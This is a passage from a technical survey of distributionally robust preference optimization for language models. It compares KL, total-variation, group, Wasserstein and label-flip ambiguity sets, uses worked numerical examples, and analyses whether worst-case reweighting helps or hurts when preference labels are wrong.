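$$\rho \max_i \ell_i + (1-\rho)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\rho}.$$

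The first term, $0.2 \times 2.127$, comes from the extra weight on the worst pair. The second, $0.8 \times 0.902$, comes from the average over the pairs left after the adversary removes the easiest. A CVaR adversary must spread its weight evenly over a fraction of the data, while a total-variation adversary can put all the weight it moves on one pair. That pair may well be mislabelled, which the next section discusses.

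Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, build total variation into preference learning in three places. For a separate reward model $r$, the problem is

$$\min_r \max_{P:\, \mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P)\le\rho} \; -\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Each step draws a minibatch, finds the worst-case weights within it using a general-purpose convex optimization package, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. The robust version of DPO uses the same objective, with the margin $m$ in place of the reward difference.

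Third, the adversary can shift weight between prompts in the reinforcement-learning step of RLHF, to minimize the policy's expected reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The policy generates one response to each prompt in the minibatch, and the weights depend on those responses' scores. A prompt can therefore gain weight because it is hard or because the policy happened to generate an unusually poor response to it. In their experiments, Mandal and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, and multiply the advantages (PPO's estimates of how much better a response did than expected) by the weights.

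In the robust DPO of Mandal and colleagues, the weights apply to whole preference pairs and rise with the loss, which depends on the label. If two pairs have similar prompts, the adversary gives more weight to the one whose label conflicts with the policy's ranking. The reweighting therefore isn't purely a shift in prompts, although Mandal and colleagues describe the method as protection against shifts in the prompt distribution.

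Computing weights batch by batch also makes the adversary weaker than the one in the objective, because most batches don't contain the worst pair in the dataset. If training draws two of the five pairs at a time, the worst-case loss at radius 0.2 averages 0.922 over all possible batches, compared with 1.147 for the five pairs together. Larger batches narrow the gap. At radius 1, though, the largest that Mandal and colleagues test, the adversary puts all the weight on the hardest pair in each minibatch.

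### Weights on groups

The adversary can also be limited to moving weight between groups of pairs, such as pairs from different countries or topics. If $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$ and $\omega_g$ the group's weight, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta \max_{\omega \in \mathcal{Q}} \sum_g \omega_g\, L_g(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the permitted group weights. Pairs in the same group always count equally. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every possible weighting, the best reply puts everything on the group with the highest average loss.

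Sagawa and colleagues introduced this approach as Group DRO in 2020, and Ramesh and colleagues brought it to preference learning in 2024 as Group Robust Preference Optimization (GRPO, an abbreviation it shares with an unrelated reinforcement-learning method). As Xu and colleagues describe it, the method computes a separate DPO loss on each group's preference data and optimizes for the worst weighting of those losses. They consider its need for known groups a limitation, because a single dataset may mix many kinds of preference without recording whose they are. However, groups can be formed without human annotation. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026), a more general method that includes group weights, forms six groups by clustering the embeddings (numerical representations) of prompts and responses.

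A common way to update the group weights is the exponentiated gradient step,

$$\omega_g \leftarrow \frac{\omega_g \exp(\eta L_g)}{\sum_h \omega_h \exp(\eta L_h)},$$

with step size $\eta$. This is the exponential reply from the KL section with a temperature of $1/\eta$, except that the adversary pays for moving away from its previous weights instead of from equal ones. The weights therefore have a memory. A group that keeps a higher loss than the others gains weight at every step, even if the difference is small, whereas KLDPO computes its weights afresh for every batch.

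Suppose the first, second and fifth pairs form one group and the third and fourth another. The average losses are 0.856 and 0.584, so an unrestricted adversary puts all its weight on the first group. The mislabelled pair then gets a third of the weight, which is less than under most of the other adversaries:

| Adversary | Weights on pairs 1 to 5 | Weighted loss | Fifth pair's share of pull |
|---|---|---|---|
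| None (ordinary DPO) | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.747 | 41% |
| KL, temperature 2 | 0.14, 0.15, 0.16, 0.18, 0.37 | 1.055 | 61% |
| KL, temperature 1 | 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14, 0.58 | 1.418 | 78% |
| KL, temperature 0.5 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.88 | 1.928 | 94% |
| Worst 40% (CVaR) | 0, 0, 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.410 | 64% |
| Total variation, radius 0.2 | 0, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.40 | 1.147 | 61% |
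| Total variation, radius 0.4 | 0, 0, 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 1.510 | 75% |
| Groups, unrestricted | 0.33, 0.33, 0, 0, 0.33 | 0.856 | 69% |

The group adversary raises the loss least, yet the mislabelled pair provides 69% of the pull, more than when the worst 40% share the weight. The other two pairs in its group are easy and contribute very little to the pull. In a large group, a few wrong labels would have much less influence on the average, and the adversary couldn't single them out.

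### Moving the data

All the adversaries so far leave the pairs unchanged, but one constrained by Wasserstein distance can alter the pairs themselves. This distance is the least total cost of moving the mass of one distribution to form another, where $c(z, z')$ is the cost of moving a unit of mass from example $z$ to example $z'$. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), explains how this differs from KL divergence. KL compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same point, so it can be undefined when they barely overlap, whereas the Wasserstein distance still measures how far apart they are. If an adversary puts any weight on an unseen example, the KL divergence becomes infinite, but the Wasserstein distance stays finite if the example is close to one in the data.

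The best reply follows from a duality theorem, which Jian and Yang state as

$$\max_{P:\, W_c(P,\hat P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \min_{\gamma \ge 0} \Big\{ \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{z}\,\big[\ell(z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_i)\big] \Big\}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a price per unit of transport. Each example moves to wherever the gain in loss, less the price of getting there, is greatest. (The left side should strictly be a supremum, since the adversary may only approach the best value.)

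For small moves this becomes a penalty on gradients. Suppose the adversary shifts each example $z_i$ by a vector $\delta_i$, with the mean of $\|\delta_i\|^2$ at most $\rho^2$. To first order, the average loss rises by the mean of $\nabla_z \ell_i \cdot \delta_i$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this rise is at most

$$\rho\, \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_z \ell_i\|^2},$$

and the adversary achieves it by shifting every example in the direction of its own gradient, in proportion to the gradient's length. So a trainer can add this term to the ordinary loss and never construct the shifted data.

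Xu and colleagues base their second algorithm, WDPO, on this penalty. They justify it with a theorem by Gao and colleagues in which the radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the dataset size $n$ grows, so the approximation is meant for small radii. Text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, so WDPO takes the gradient with respect to the output of the embedding layer, which represents each token as a vector. A shifted embedding may not correspond to any text a user could write.

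In practice, WDPO also drops the square root from its gradient term, because the root covers the whole dataset and estimating it from the few examples on one processor is noisy. Each example instead gets the loss $\ell_i + \rho_o \|\nabla_z \ell_i\|^2$. Xu and colleagues justify this by noting that $\sqrt{x} < x$ when $x > 1$. If the mean squared gradient is below 1, this argument fails and the new term is weaker than the original. The squared term can also be justified by removing the limit on the adversary's shifts and subtracting $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2$ from its payoff for each shift, with $\gamma$ fixed. To first order, the adversary's best reply is then $\delta = \nabla_z \ell_i/\gamma$ and its net gain is $\|\nabla_z \ell_i\|^2/(2\gamma)$, so $\rho_o = 1/(2\gamma)$. Like KLDPO, the practical version of WDPO thus replaces a limit on the adversary with a penalty on its shifts.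 The gradient term requires a second gradient computation, and Xu and colleagues ran only KLDPO on their 8-billion-parameter model because of limited computing resources.

In the five-pair example, suppose that moving an embedding by one unit can change any pair's margin by one. The length of each gradient is the pull $\sigma(-m)$ from the earlier table, and the root mean square of the five is 0.50. At radius 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 and the loss rises from 0.747 to about 1.00. Every pair still has a weight of 0.2, but the fifth moves furthest, by 0.88, which takes its margin from −2 to −2.88. The first moves by only 0.12. The adversary again makes its largest changes to the pairs the policy gets wrong. Chu and colleagues instead place the Wasserstein ball around the policy's margins.

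### Changing the labels

Xu and colleagues define their distributions over prompts, responses and labels together, so a Wasserstein adversary could in principle flip a label if the distance between the two labels is finite. The gradient penalty does not account for label flips, because the label is the only part of a preference pair that a gradient cannot shift, as it has only two values.

Jian and Yang's TPO explicitly includes label changes in its ambiguity set, which has three levels, each with its own radius. The adversary may shift weight between groups, move the prompts within each group, and flip a fraction of the labels on each pair. The two responses in each pair stay fixed because they come from a dataset collected beforehand. The adversary may choose within each level independently of the others, so the trainer can work out the worst labels first, then the worst prompts, then the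 worst group weights.

The label level has an exact solution. If the adversary may flip a label with probability at most $\rho_S$, and chooses probability $q$, the expected loss is $(1-q)\,\ell(m) + q\,\ell(-m)$. Since $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, this equals $\ell(m) + qm$. The adversary uses its full allowance if the margin is positive and does nothing if it is negative, which gives

$$\bar\ell(m) = \ell(m) + \rho_S \max(m, 0).$$

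Unlike the ordinary DPO loss, this loss has its minimum at a finite margin. That margin is $m = \log\frac{1-\rho_S}{\rho_S}$ if the radius $\rho_S$ is below one half (2.20 for a radius of 0.1), and zero otherwise. Training on this loss doesn't push the policy's margin past this minimum, even on a label it has fitted perfectly. The same margin would be optimal if a fraction $\rho_S$ of the labels on a pair were actually reversed.

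At $\rho_S = 0.1$, the losses of the first three pairs rise by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and the others don't change, so the average loss rises to 0.817. The adversary can add wrong labels, but it leaves the one already on the fifth pair because correcting it would lower the loss. The pull of each pair with a positive margin falls by 0.1, which raises the fifth pair's share of the total pull from 41% to 48%.

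For the prompts, TPO searches for a bad embedding directly instead of using a gradient penalty. Changing a response has infinite cost, and shifting the prompt's embedding by $\delta$ costs $\frac{1}{2}\|\delta\|^2$. Each training step then has three stages:

1. For every pair in the batch, start at $\delta = 0$ and take several gradient steps that raise $\bar\ell - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2$, keeping $\|\delta\|^2$ at or below twice the prompt radius.
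2. Estimate each group's loss on the shifted prompts, raise the weights of the groups with high losses by an exponentiated gradient step, and bring the weights back within the group radius, which is a total-variation distance from the groups' shares of the training data.
3. Hold the shifts and weights fixed, and take a gradient step on the policy.

Jian and Yang fix $\gamma$ in advance because optimizing it at every step would take too much computation. They also limit $\delta$, because the original radius only constrains how far prompts move on average and would let the adversary move a few prompts a long way. When the label and prompt radii are zero, the objective is that of Group DRO. Jian and Yang regard the method of Ramesh and colleagues as a special case of TPO with only the group level switched on.

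### Which shifts each set can express

Reweighting can represent a change in people's preferences if the data contain examples of the other preference. Suppose there are 100 pairs, each with one long and one short response, and the label favours the long response in 90 of them and the short one in 10. To reach an even split, the adversary raises the weight of each of the 10 from 0.01 to 0.05 and cuts the other weights to about 0.0056. This requires a KL radius of 0.51, a total-variation radius of 0.4, or a weight cap that corresponds to the worst 20%. An adversary that can flip labels gets the same split by reversing 40 of the 90.

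If all 100 labels favour the long response, reweighting them cannot produce a label for the short response, whereas flipping 50 of them produces 50. In theory, an adversary constrained by total variation distance can partly avoid this limit, because a distribution that puts 10% of its mass on unseen pairs is only 0.1 away from the data. The algorithms of Mandal and colleagues exclude such distributions because they assign weights only to pairs in the minibatch.

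The KL set is also broader in theory than in the algorithm. Xu and colleagues define KLDPO's ideal objective around the true distribution of preferences, which under Bradley–Terry gives both labels on every pair some probability, so the adversary can turn a 90% preference into an even split at the same divergence of 0.51. In training, the set is centred on a finite dataset where most pairs have one label, and the adversary can use only the disagreement in the sample.

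| Set | What the adversary changes | Can it create a missing label? | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Weight of each pair | No | KLDPO |
| Total variation | Weight of each pair | Not when it only sets weights | Robust reward learning and DPO (Mandal and colleagues) |
| Groups | Weight of each group | No | Group Robust Preference Optimization |
| Wasserstein | Embeddings of the text | In the definition, not with the gradient penalty | WDPO |
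| Three levels | Group weights, prompt embeddings, labels | Yes | TPO |

The division is similar for prompts. If 5% of the training prompts are about medicine, an adversary that reweights the data can prepare the policy for users who ask mostly about medicine, but not for users who ask about a subject missing from the data. An adversary that shifts embeddings can also cover new prompts, such as paraphrases, if their embeddings are close to those of existing prompts. A new subject may lie outside any radius at which the gradient penalty is still a good approximation.

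## Whether worst-case weights protect against wrong labels

Worst-case weights come with a promise of protection. Chu and colleagues, for example, claim that their robust reweighting keeps noisy or biased labels from derailing training. The argument for such claims has three premises:

1. If the ambiguity set contains the clean distribution (the one the data would have without labelling errors), the worst-case loss is at least as high as the clean loss.
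2. The radius is large enough for the set to contain the clean distribution.
3. A policy that minimizes the worst-case loss does well on clean data.

The bound on the clean loss holds, but an adversary with enough freedom to remove a realistic amount of noise can also amplify that noise until the best policy learns little or nothing.

### The bound on the clean loss

The worst-case loss is a maximum over the ambiguity set, so it can't be lower than the loss under any distribution in the set. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) states a version for CVaR, in which the average loss on any group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is at most $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$. The paper is concerned with demographic groups, but the bound also applies to the correctly labelled pairs if they make up at least that fraction.

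In the five-pair example, 80% of the labels are correct, so the adversary needs a cap of 0.25 on each weight. The bound then holds, because the worst-case loss is 0.902 and the average loss on the four correctly labelled pairs is 0.402. However, the wrong label contributes 59% of the worst-case loss.

### The radius that random flips require

Suppose that clean labels are certain and that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them flip at random. To get back to the clean distribution, the adversary must remove all the weight from the wrong labels and multiply the weight of the correct ones by $1/(1-\varepsilon)$. The KL divergence of the clean distribution from the noisy one is therefore

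$$\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon} = -\log(1-\varepsilon),$$

which is 0.288 when 25% of the labels flip. The total-variation distance is simply $\varepsilon$. If the clean labels are themselves uncertain, the distances are smaller. A 90/10 preference becomes 70/30 after 25% flips, and the divergence is 0.116.

If the adversary moves margins, as in the game of Chu and colleagues, the Wasserstein distance it needs to undo flipped labels depends on how large the margins are. A flip reverses the sign of a margin, so a margin of 1 becomes −1 and the adversary must move it back by 2. If every correct margin is 1 and 25% of the labels are flipped, undoing the flips takes a Wasserstein distance of $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$.

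| Labels flipped | KL divergence | Total variation | Wasserstein distance, if correct margins are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.051 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 25% | 0.288 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0.511 | 0.40 | 0.8 |

Chu and colleagues recommend a radius between 0.005 and 0.02 for capable models and between 0.01 and 0.05 for smaller ones. At margins of 1, a radius of 0.05 covers 2.5% flipped labels and a radius of 0.005 covers 0.25%. They advise scaling the radius with the expected noise, but they report that performance falls at a radius of 0.1, which would cover only 5% at the same margins. When margins are smaller, the same radius covers more flips. If every correct margin is 0.1, a radius of 0.05 is enough for 25%. A fixed radius therefore covers less noise as the margins grow during training.

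*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the share of wrong labels does not shrink as a preference dataset grows. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that annotators and language-model judges keep making errors however many pairs they label. By contrast, the radius in the theorem behind WDPO's gradient penalty shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. With a constant of one, it is 0.004 for a dataset of 60,000 pairs. A shrinking radius suits sampling error, which also falls as data accumulate, but not labeling errors that persist.

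When each pair appears only once, reweighting also can't supply a correct label that is missing from the data. At best, the adversary could help the policy by giving the mislabelled pairs zero weight, which again requires a radius of 0.288 when they make up 25% of the data.

Removing mislabelled pairs leaves a fair sample of the clean data if the labels were flipped at random, but it may not if the errors were systematic. For example, if labellers always choose the longer response, deleting their mistakes leaves only pairs in which the longer response is better. A policy trained on these correctly labelled pairs could learn that longer responses are always better.

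Kim and colleagues meet the same obstacle in DPO-PRO, a method whose adversary changes the label probability on each pair instead of the pair's weight. If $q$ is the recorded probability that one response is preferred, the adversary may choose any probability $p$ with

$$(p-q)^2 \le \rho\, q(1-q).$$

When a pair has a single hard label, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the right side is zero and the method is identical to DPO. The adversary has an effect only when the labels are soft, such as averages over several annotators.

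### A comparison with 75% correct labels

Coverage would still help little if the policy that minimizes the worst-case loss did badly on clean data. For example, if one comparison appears many times and 75% of its labels are correct, the margin that minimizes the DPO loss is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.75. If clean labels always favour the better response, the margin should be as large as possible, so DPO's margin is already too small.

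Now let the adversary use exponential weights at temperature 1. With a margin of $u$ for the better response, a correct label gets a weight proportional to $1+e^{-u}$ and a wrong one a weight proportional to $1+e^{u}$. The ratio of the two is $e^{-u}$. In the formula of Qu and colleagues for the best weighted margin, the logarithm of this ratio is added to DPO's answer, which gives

$$u = \log 3 - u, \qquad u = \tfrac{1}{2}\log 3 = 0.55.$$

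The preference probability falls to 0.63, further from the clean answer. The loss on a correct label rises from 0.288 to 0.456.

For a general temperature $\tau$ and a share $q$ of labels for one response, the same calculation gives

$$u^* = \frac{\tau}{1+\tau}\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

So the adversary shrinks DPO's margin by a constant factor and never changes its sign. In the earlier example of the padded answer, biased labellers produce a margin of −0.55 for the better response, which shrinks to −0.28 at temperature 1. The policy still prefers the worse response, but less confidently.

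At temperature 1, the adversary's weights on the 75/25 comparison have a KL divergence of only 0.033, far below the 0.288 needed to reach the clean distribution. A larger radius makes things worse, because raising the share of wrong labels from 25% to 50% takes a radius of only 0.144, half of what removing them takes. Once the adversary can make the two labels equally frequent, the policy's best margin is zero.

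| Adversary | Contains the clean distribution? | Wrong labels' share of the weight | Best margin | Loss on a correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | No | 25% | 1.10 | 0.288 |
| KL, temperature 1 | No | 37% | 0.55 | 0.456 |
| Weights at most 4/3 of normal (CVaR) | Yes | Up to 33% | 0.69 | 0.405 |
| Total variation, radius 0.25 | Yes | Up to 50% | 0 | 0.693 |
| KL, radius 0.288 | Yes | Up to 61% | 0 | 0.693 |

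With a KL radius just large enough to cover the flips, the best margin falls to zero at a flip rate of 20%. At 10% flips it is 1.04, compared with 2.20 for DPO. The weight cap reduces the margin less because it stops the adversary from concentrating on the wrong labels, and the margin stays positive until a third of the labels are wrong. Even so, training against any adversary in the table gives worse results on clean labels than ordinary DPO.

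The result for the KL radius of 0.288 also holds for a whole dataset of such comparisons if the policy can set each margin separately. The adversary gives the wrong labels half the weight in every comparison, so no policy can do better than the reference model.

Real pairs usually have one label each, and a large network may be able to fit them all. But the bound and the clean loss can still move in opposite directions. Suppose training on the five pairs moves the mislabelled pair's margin from −2 to 0 and leaves the other margins unchanged. Under the cap of 0.25, the worst-case loss falls from 0.902 to 0.543. The average loss over the five pairs, computed with the correct labels, rises from 0.347 to 0.460 because the policy no longer prefers the better response in the mislabelled pair.

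With the adversary of Chu and colleagues, something different can happen. They show that if margins may take any value, the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball of radius $\epsilon$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(m_i) + \epsilon.$$

The radius adds only a constant to this bound, which doesn't affect the gradient, so minimizing the bound gives exactly the same policy as DPO, whatever the noise. Chu and colleagues consider the unrestricted case too narrow for practice, and their algorithm limits the margins to a window and approximates the loss with straight lines. Any protection against wrong labels has to come from these changes or from how the algorithm uses the resulting weights.

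Their theorems don't settle this either. One shows that the policy's expected loss rises by at most $\epsilon$ anywhere in the ball, but this is true of every policy, because the DPO loss never changes faster than the margin. Another bounds the policy's regret by $2\epsilon$, where regret is how much better some other policy would have done on the same distribution. But they define performance as an average over a given distribution of margins, and that average is the same for every policy, so the regret is zero for DPO as well.

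### Outliers and tests with flipped labels

Researchers knew about this weakness before anyone applied robust optimization to preference pairs. In 2021, Zhai and colleagues found that robust optimization did worse than ordinary training on real tasks and that its accuracy jumped up and down from one stage of training to the next. They traced the problem to outliers, which are examples that don't fit the general pattern, including those with wrong labels. Outliers make up a larger share of the high-loss examples an adversary looks for than of the whole dataset.

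Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. They trained a small network in the ordinary way, with CVaR, and with an adversary limited by chi-squared divergence, which measures squared changes in the weights. Both robust methods were less accurate than ordinary training, on average and for the worst-off demographic group. They then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss and retrained, repeating this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, the robust methods became accurate and stable.

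This alone could mean that removing hard examples makes any dataset easier, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may delete good examples and miss bad ones. The next step is more convincing. They flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data at random, which barely affected ordinary training but badly hurt the accuracy and stability of both robust methods. Since they introduced these errors themselves, there is little doubt about the cause. (Their remedy, which trims the highest losses before the adversary sees them, belongs with the methods in the next section.)

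Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, note that CVaR and related methods provably give more importance to extreme data points, and warn that the ambiguity sets these methods use could amplify the effect of outliers.

Preference learning has fewer direct tests, but Kim and colleagues ran one with DPO-PRO. They took preference probabilities for UltraFeedback from a reward model, mixed in 30% or 60% flips, and trained Phi-3-mini, a small language model. The table shows how often the same reward model preferred the trained model's response to the dataset's chosen one. The DPO-PRO results are the best of three radii, which favours that method.

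| Labels flipped | DPO-PRO | DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 29.8% | 29.4% |
| 30% | 27.8% | 28.2% | 29.1% |
| 60% | 24.1% | 21.8% | 21.4% |

In Kim and colleagues' reward-model results, DPO-PRO does worse than both alternatives at 30% noise, although they say it does best at every noise level. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, it also trails at 30% and leads only at 60%.

The 75/25 calculation helps explain this pattern. If clean preferences were certain, flipping 30% of the labels would leave 70% correct. DPO's best margin would be 0.85, and DPO-PRO would cut it to 0.22 at its largest tested radius, 0.1. Flipping 60% would make most labels wrong, so DPO would learn the wrong order, with a margin of −0.41, while DPO-PRO's margin would stay at zero. DPO-PRO's caution therefore reduces accuracy when most labels are right but limits the damage when most are wrong. The calculation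 doesn't explain DPO-PRO's lead without noise, which it achieved at the smallest radius.

A second experiment suggests that worst-case weights do protect against wrong labels. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3 (8B) to write reward functions that decide which mothers in a health programme receive phone calls. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons against the training data's reward functions, DPO won 45.0% and Dr. DPO won 54.8%. Without flips, DPO-PRO won 35.3%, DPO 55.0% and Dr. DPO 40.0%. The evidence is weak because adding wrong labels nearly doubled DPO-PRO's win rate, which is odd, and because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training pairs and judged the results.

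Dr. DPO's weights rise with the probability that the policy gives to the label, as *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, so it favours pairs the policy already agrees with. KLDPO's adversary does the reverse. Dr. DPO is therefore not an example of worst-case weighting in these tests, despite its name (short for "distributionally robustifying DPO").

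### When caution is right

The minority labels discussed so far have been mistakes. If a quarter of users really prefer the other response, the true preference rate is 75% rather than 100%, and a smaller margin can be a sensible hedge. Xu and colleagues illustrate their method with such a case, in which most people in the training population favour one response but the model then serves a population that favours the other.

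For the 75/25 comparison, the two policies have the following expected losses when the share of users who hold the majority view changes:

| Share with the majority view in deployment | DPO, margin 1.10 | KL at temperature 1, margin 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.288 | 0.456 |
| 75% | 0.562 | 0.593 |
| 50% | 0.837 | 0.730 |
| 25% | 1.112 | 0.868 |

The cautious policy is better once the majority's share drops below about 69%. At 75%, where deployment matches the training data, it is worse by 0.03. In the first row, where the minority labels are errors, it is worse by 0.17. Whether to use it depends on what the 25% of minority labels represent, and the labels alone aren't enough to determine that.

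Worst-case weights can also help when the policy's mistakes are concentrated in one group of prompts. Suppose 900 pairs concern everyday questions and 100 concern medicine. The policy ranks all the everyday responses correctly with a margin of 2, but 45 of the everyday labels are wrong. The medical labels are all correct, but the policy ranks every medical pair wrongly, with a margin of −1. The average loss is 0.227 on the everyday pairs and 1.313 on the medical ones, so an adversary that weights groups will emphasize medicine, where the policy needs to improve. An adversary that picks the worst 4.5% of individual pairs will select exactly the 45 mislabeled ones.

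Averaging over a group protects against scattered errors but not errors concentrated in that group. If the policy ranked the medical responses correctly with a margin of 2, but 40% of the medical labels were wrong, the group's average loss would be 0.927. The adversary would still emphasize medicine, this time because the labels are wrong.

The clearest reason to use worst-case training is that data may change between training and deployment, which is the problem its developers mostly address. Mandal and colleagues study new kinds of prompts and report that robust training improves accuracy on unfamiliar datasets on average, most clearly on reasoning. Xu and colleagues study changed preferences and distinguish their work from methods for corrupted labels. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026), which extends the worst case to rankings of several responses, also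 treats correcting flipped labels and robustness to changed data as separate lines of research.

A real project may face both distribution shift and outliers in its training data, and Li and colleagues argue for handling them separately. They say that enlarging the ambiguity set to cover errors in the training data treats those errors much as if they would occur in deployment. They instead define the worst case around the clean distribution and use the contaminated data to estimate what they need to know about it. Their problem reduces to ordinary learning with outliers when there is no shift, and to ordinary robust optimization when there are no outliers.

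If an adversary has corrupted a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training data, the algorithm approximates the best worst-case loss with an error that grows like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The proof requires the loss to be convex in a linear function of the features, and the uncorrupted features to have bounded covariance. A log-linear policy trained with DPO can meet the condition on the loss, but a neural policy does not.

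## Weights chosen to discount wrong labels

If pairs with wrong labels tend to have high losses, a trainer can give high-loss pairs less weight instead of more, as Dr. DPO does. Other methods delete or cap the pairs with the highest losses, correct the loss for a known error rate, or learn the weights from a separate objective.

### The sign in Dr. DPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, define the Dr. DPO loss as

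$$-\tau \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \exp(-\ell_i/\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature (they write $\beta'$). Its gradient is a weighted sum of the ordinary DPO gradients, with weights

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-\ell_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-\ell_j/\tau)}.$$

These are the KL adversary's formulas with the sign of the temperature reversed, so a pair's weight falls as its loss rises.

Wu and colleagues present this as robust optimization, but their objective maximizes the expected log-likelihood of the labels, which is minus the loss. It therefore selects the most favourable distribution in the ambiguity set, and training becomes the cooperative game in which both players minimize:

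$$\min_\theta \min_w \Big\{ \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i + \tau \sum_i w_i \log(n w_i) \Big\}.$$

Their worked example has two pairs with log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0. At temperature 0.1, nearly all the weight goes to the first pair, and the weighted total rises from −1.1 to −0.2. They call this a worst-case distribution, although it makes the labels look more likely.

The sign also undermines one of their theorems, which states that the Dr. DPO loss, plus a sampling term that vanishes for large datasets, is an upper bound on the loss under any distribution in the ambiguity set. The five pairs are a counterexample. The observed distribution always belongs to the set, and its mean loss here is 0.747, but the Dr. DPO loss at temperature 1 is 0.561. Copying the five pairs many times makes the sampling term negligible and changes neither number. The proof goes wrong by bounding the log-likelihood from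 above, which bounds the loss from below.

Later papers have repeated or added to the confusion. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* describes Dr. DPO as a hedge against worst-case noise. *PORT* (2026), which reweights individual tokens, describes Dr. DPO's weights as based on estimated noise rates, although Wu and colleagues set out to avoid such estimates.

The formula makes good sense as a way to discount wrong labels. At temperature 1, $\exp(-\ell)$ equals $\sigma(m)$, and the five pairs get weights of 0.31, 0.26, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.04. Multiplying each weight by the pull $\sigma(-m)$ gives a weighted pull proportional to $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which peaks at margin zero and falls off on both sides. The mislabelled fifth pair, at margin −2, now has the same pull as the first pair, at margin 2, and its share of the total drops from 41% to 12%. But if its label were right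 and the policy wrong, the weighting would slow the policy's correction just as much. At margin −5, a pair has less than 3% of the weighted pull of a pair at margin zero.

On a single comparison labelled 75/25, worst-case weights at temperature 1 shrank the best margin from 1.10 to 0.55. Under Dr. DPO, the logarithm of the weight ratio between the two labels is $u/\tau$ instead of $-u/\tau$, so

$$u = \log 3 + \frac{u}{\tau}, \qquad u^* = \frac{\tau}{\tau-1}\log 3 \quad \text{for } \tau > 1.$$

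At temperature 2, the best margin is 2.20. At temperature 1, which Wu and colleagues recommend as a default, no finite margin solves the equation, and training pushes the margin up without limit. This is right if the 25% are errors, but if a quarter of users really hold the minority view, the policy learns to ignore them. The result is worst under systematic bias, because the margin for the better, unpadded answer, which was −0.55 with biased labellers, now falls towards minus infinity.

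Below temperature 1, the result also depends on where training starts. At temperature 0.5, the equation gives $u = -1.10$, which is a tipping point, not a minimum. A policy that starts above this value moves towards the majority's label, and one that starts below it moves towards the minority's.

### Trimming and capping

Dr. DPO reduces the weight of a suspicious pair but never removes it. DORO, the method of Zhai and colleagues, removes part of the data and then lets an adversary loose on the rest:

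$$\min_\theta\; \min_{P'}\; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(P')} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell].$$

Here $P'$ is what remains after removing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data and rescaling, and $\mathcal{P}(P')$ is the ambiguity set around it. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes the removal as an additional "optimistic" layer. Without an adversary, the problem reduces to plain trimming. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) derives this from the average loss being linear in the weights, which makes it best to keep the data with the lowest losses first.

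With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, DORO drops the fifth pair. If the adversary may then pick the worst half of what remains, it gives 0.5 each to the third and fourth pairs, which are hard but correctly labelled. This is the intended result, but it depends on choosing $\varepsilon$ well. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, trimming removes only half of the fifth pair's weight, and the adversary doubles what is left, so the pair ends up with a weight of 0.22, slightly more than in ordinary DPO. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, trimming also removes the fourth pair, whose label is correct.

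The DORO algorithm chooses which data to trim at each gradient step. Zhai and colleagues point out that it therefore needs no retraining, discards no data permanently, and can handle data that arrive during training.

Li and colleagues regard the algorithm as a heuristic, because it can keep the outliers and discard the clean data. In their example, the task is to estimate the centre of a cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, the loss is squared distance, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points are outliers that all lie at one point, $\sqrt{d}$ from the centre. The first estimate is the ordinary average, which is shifted from the centre by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ towards the outliers. If the clean points have unit variance in each dimension, their squared distance from this estimate is typically about $(1+\varepsilon^2)\,d$, while that of the outliers is about $(1-\varepsilon)^2 d$. With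 10% outliers, these distances are $1.01d$ and $0.81d$, so trimming removes clean points and the next estimate moves even closer to the outliers.

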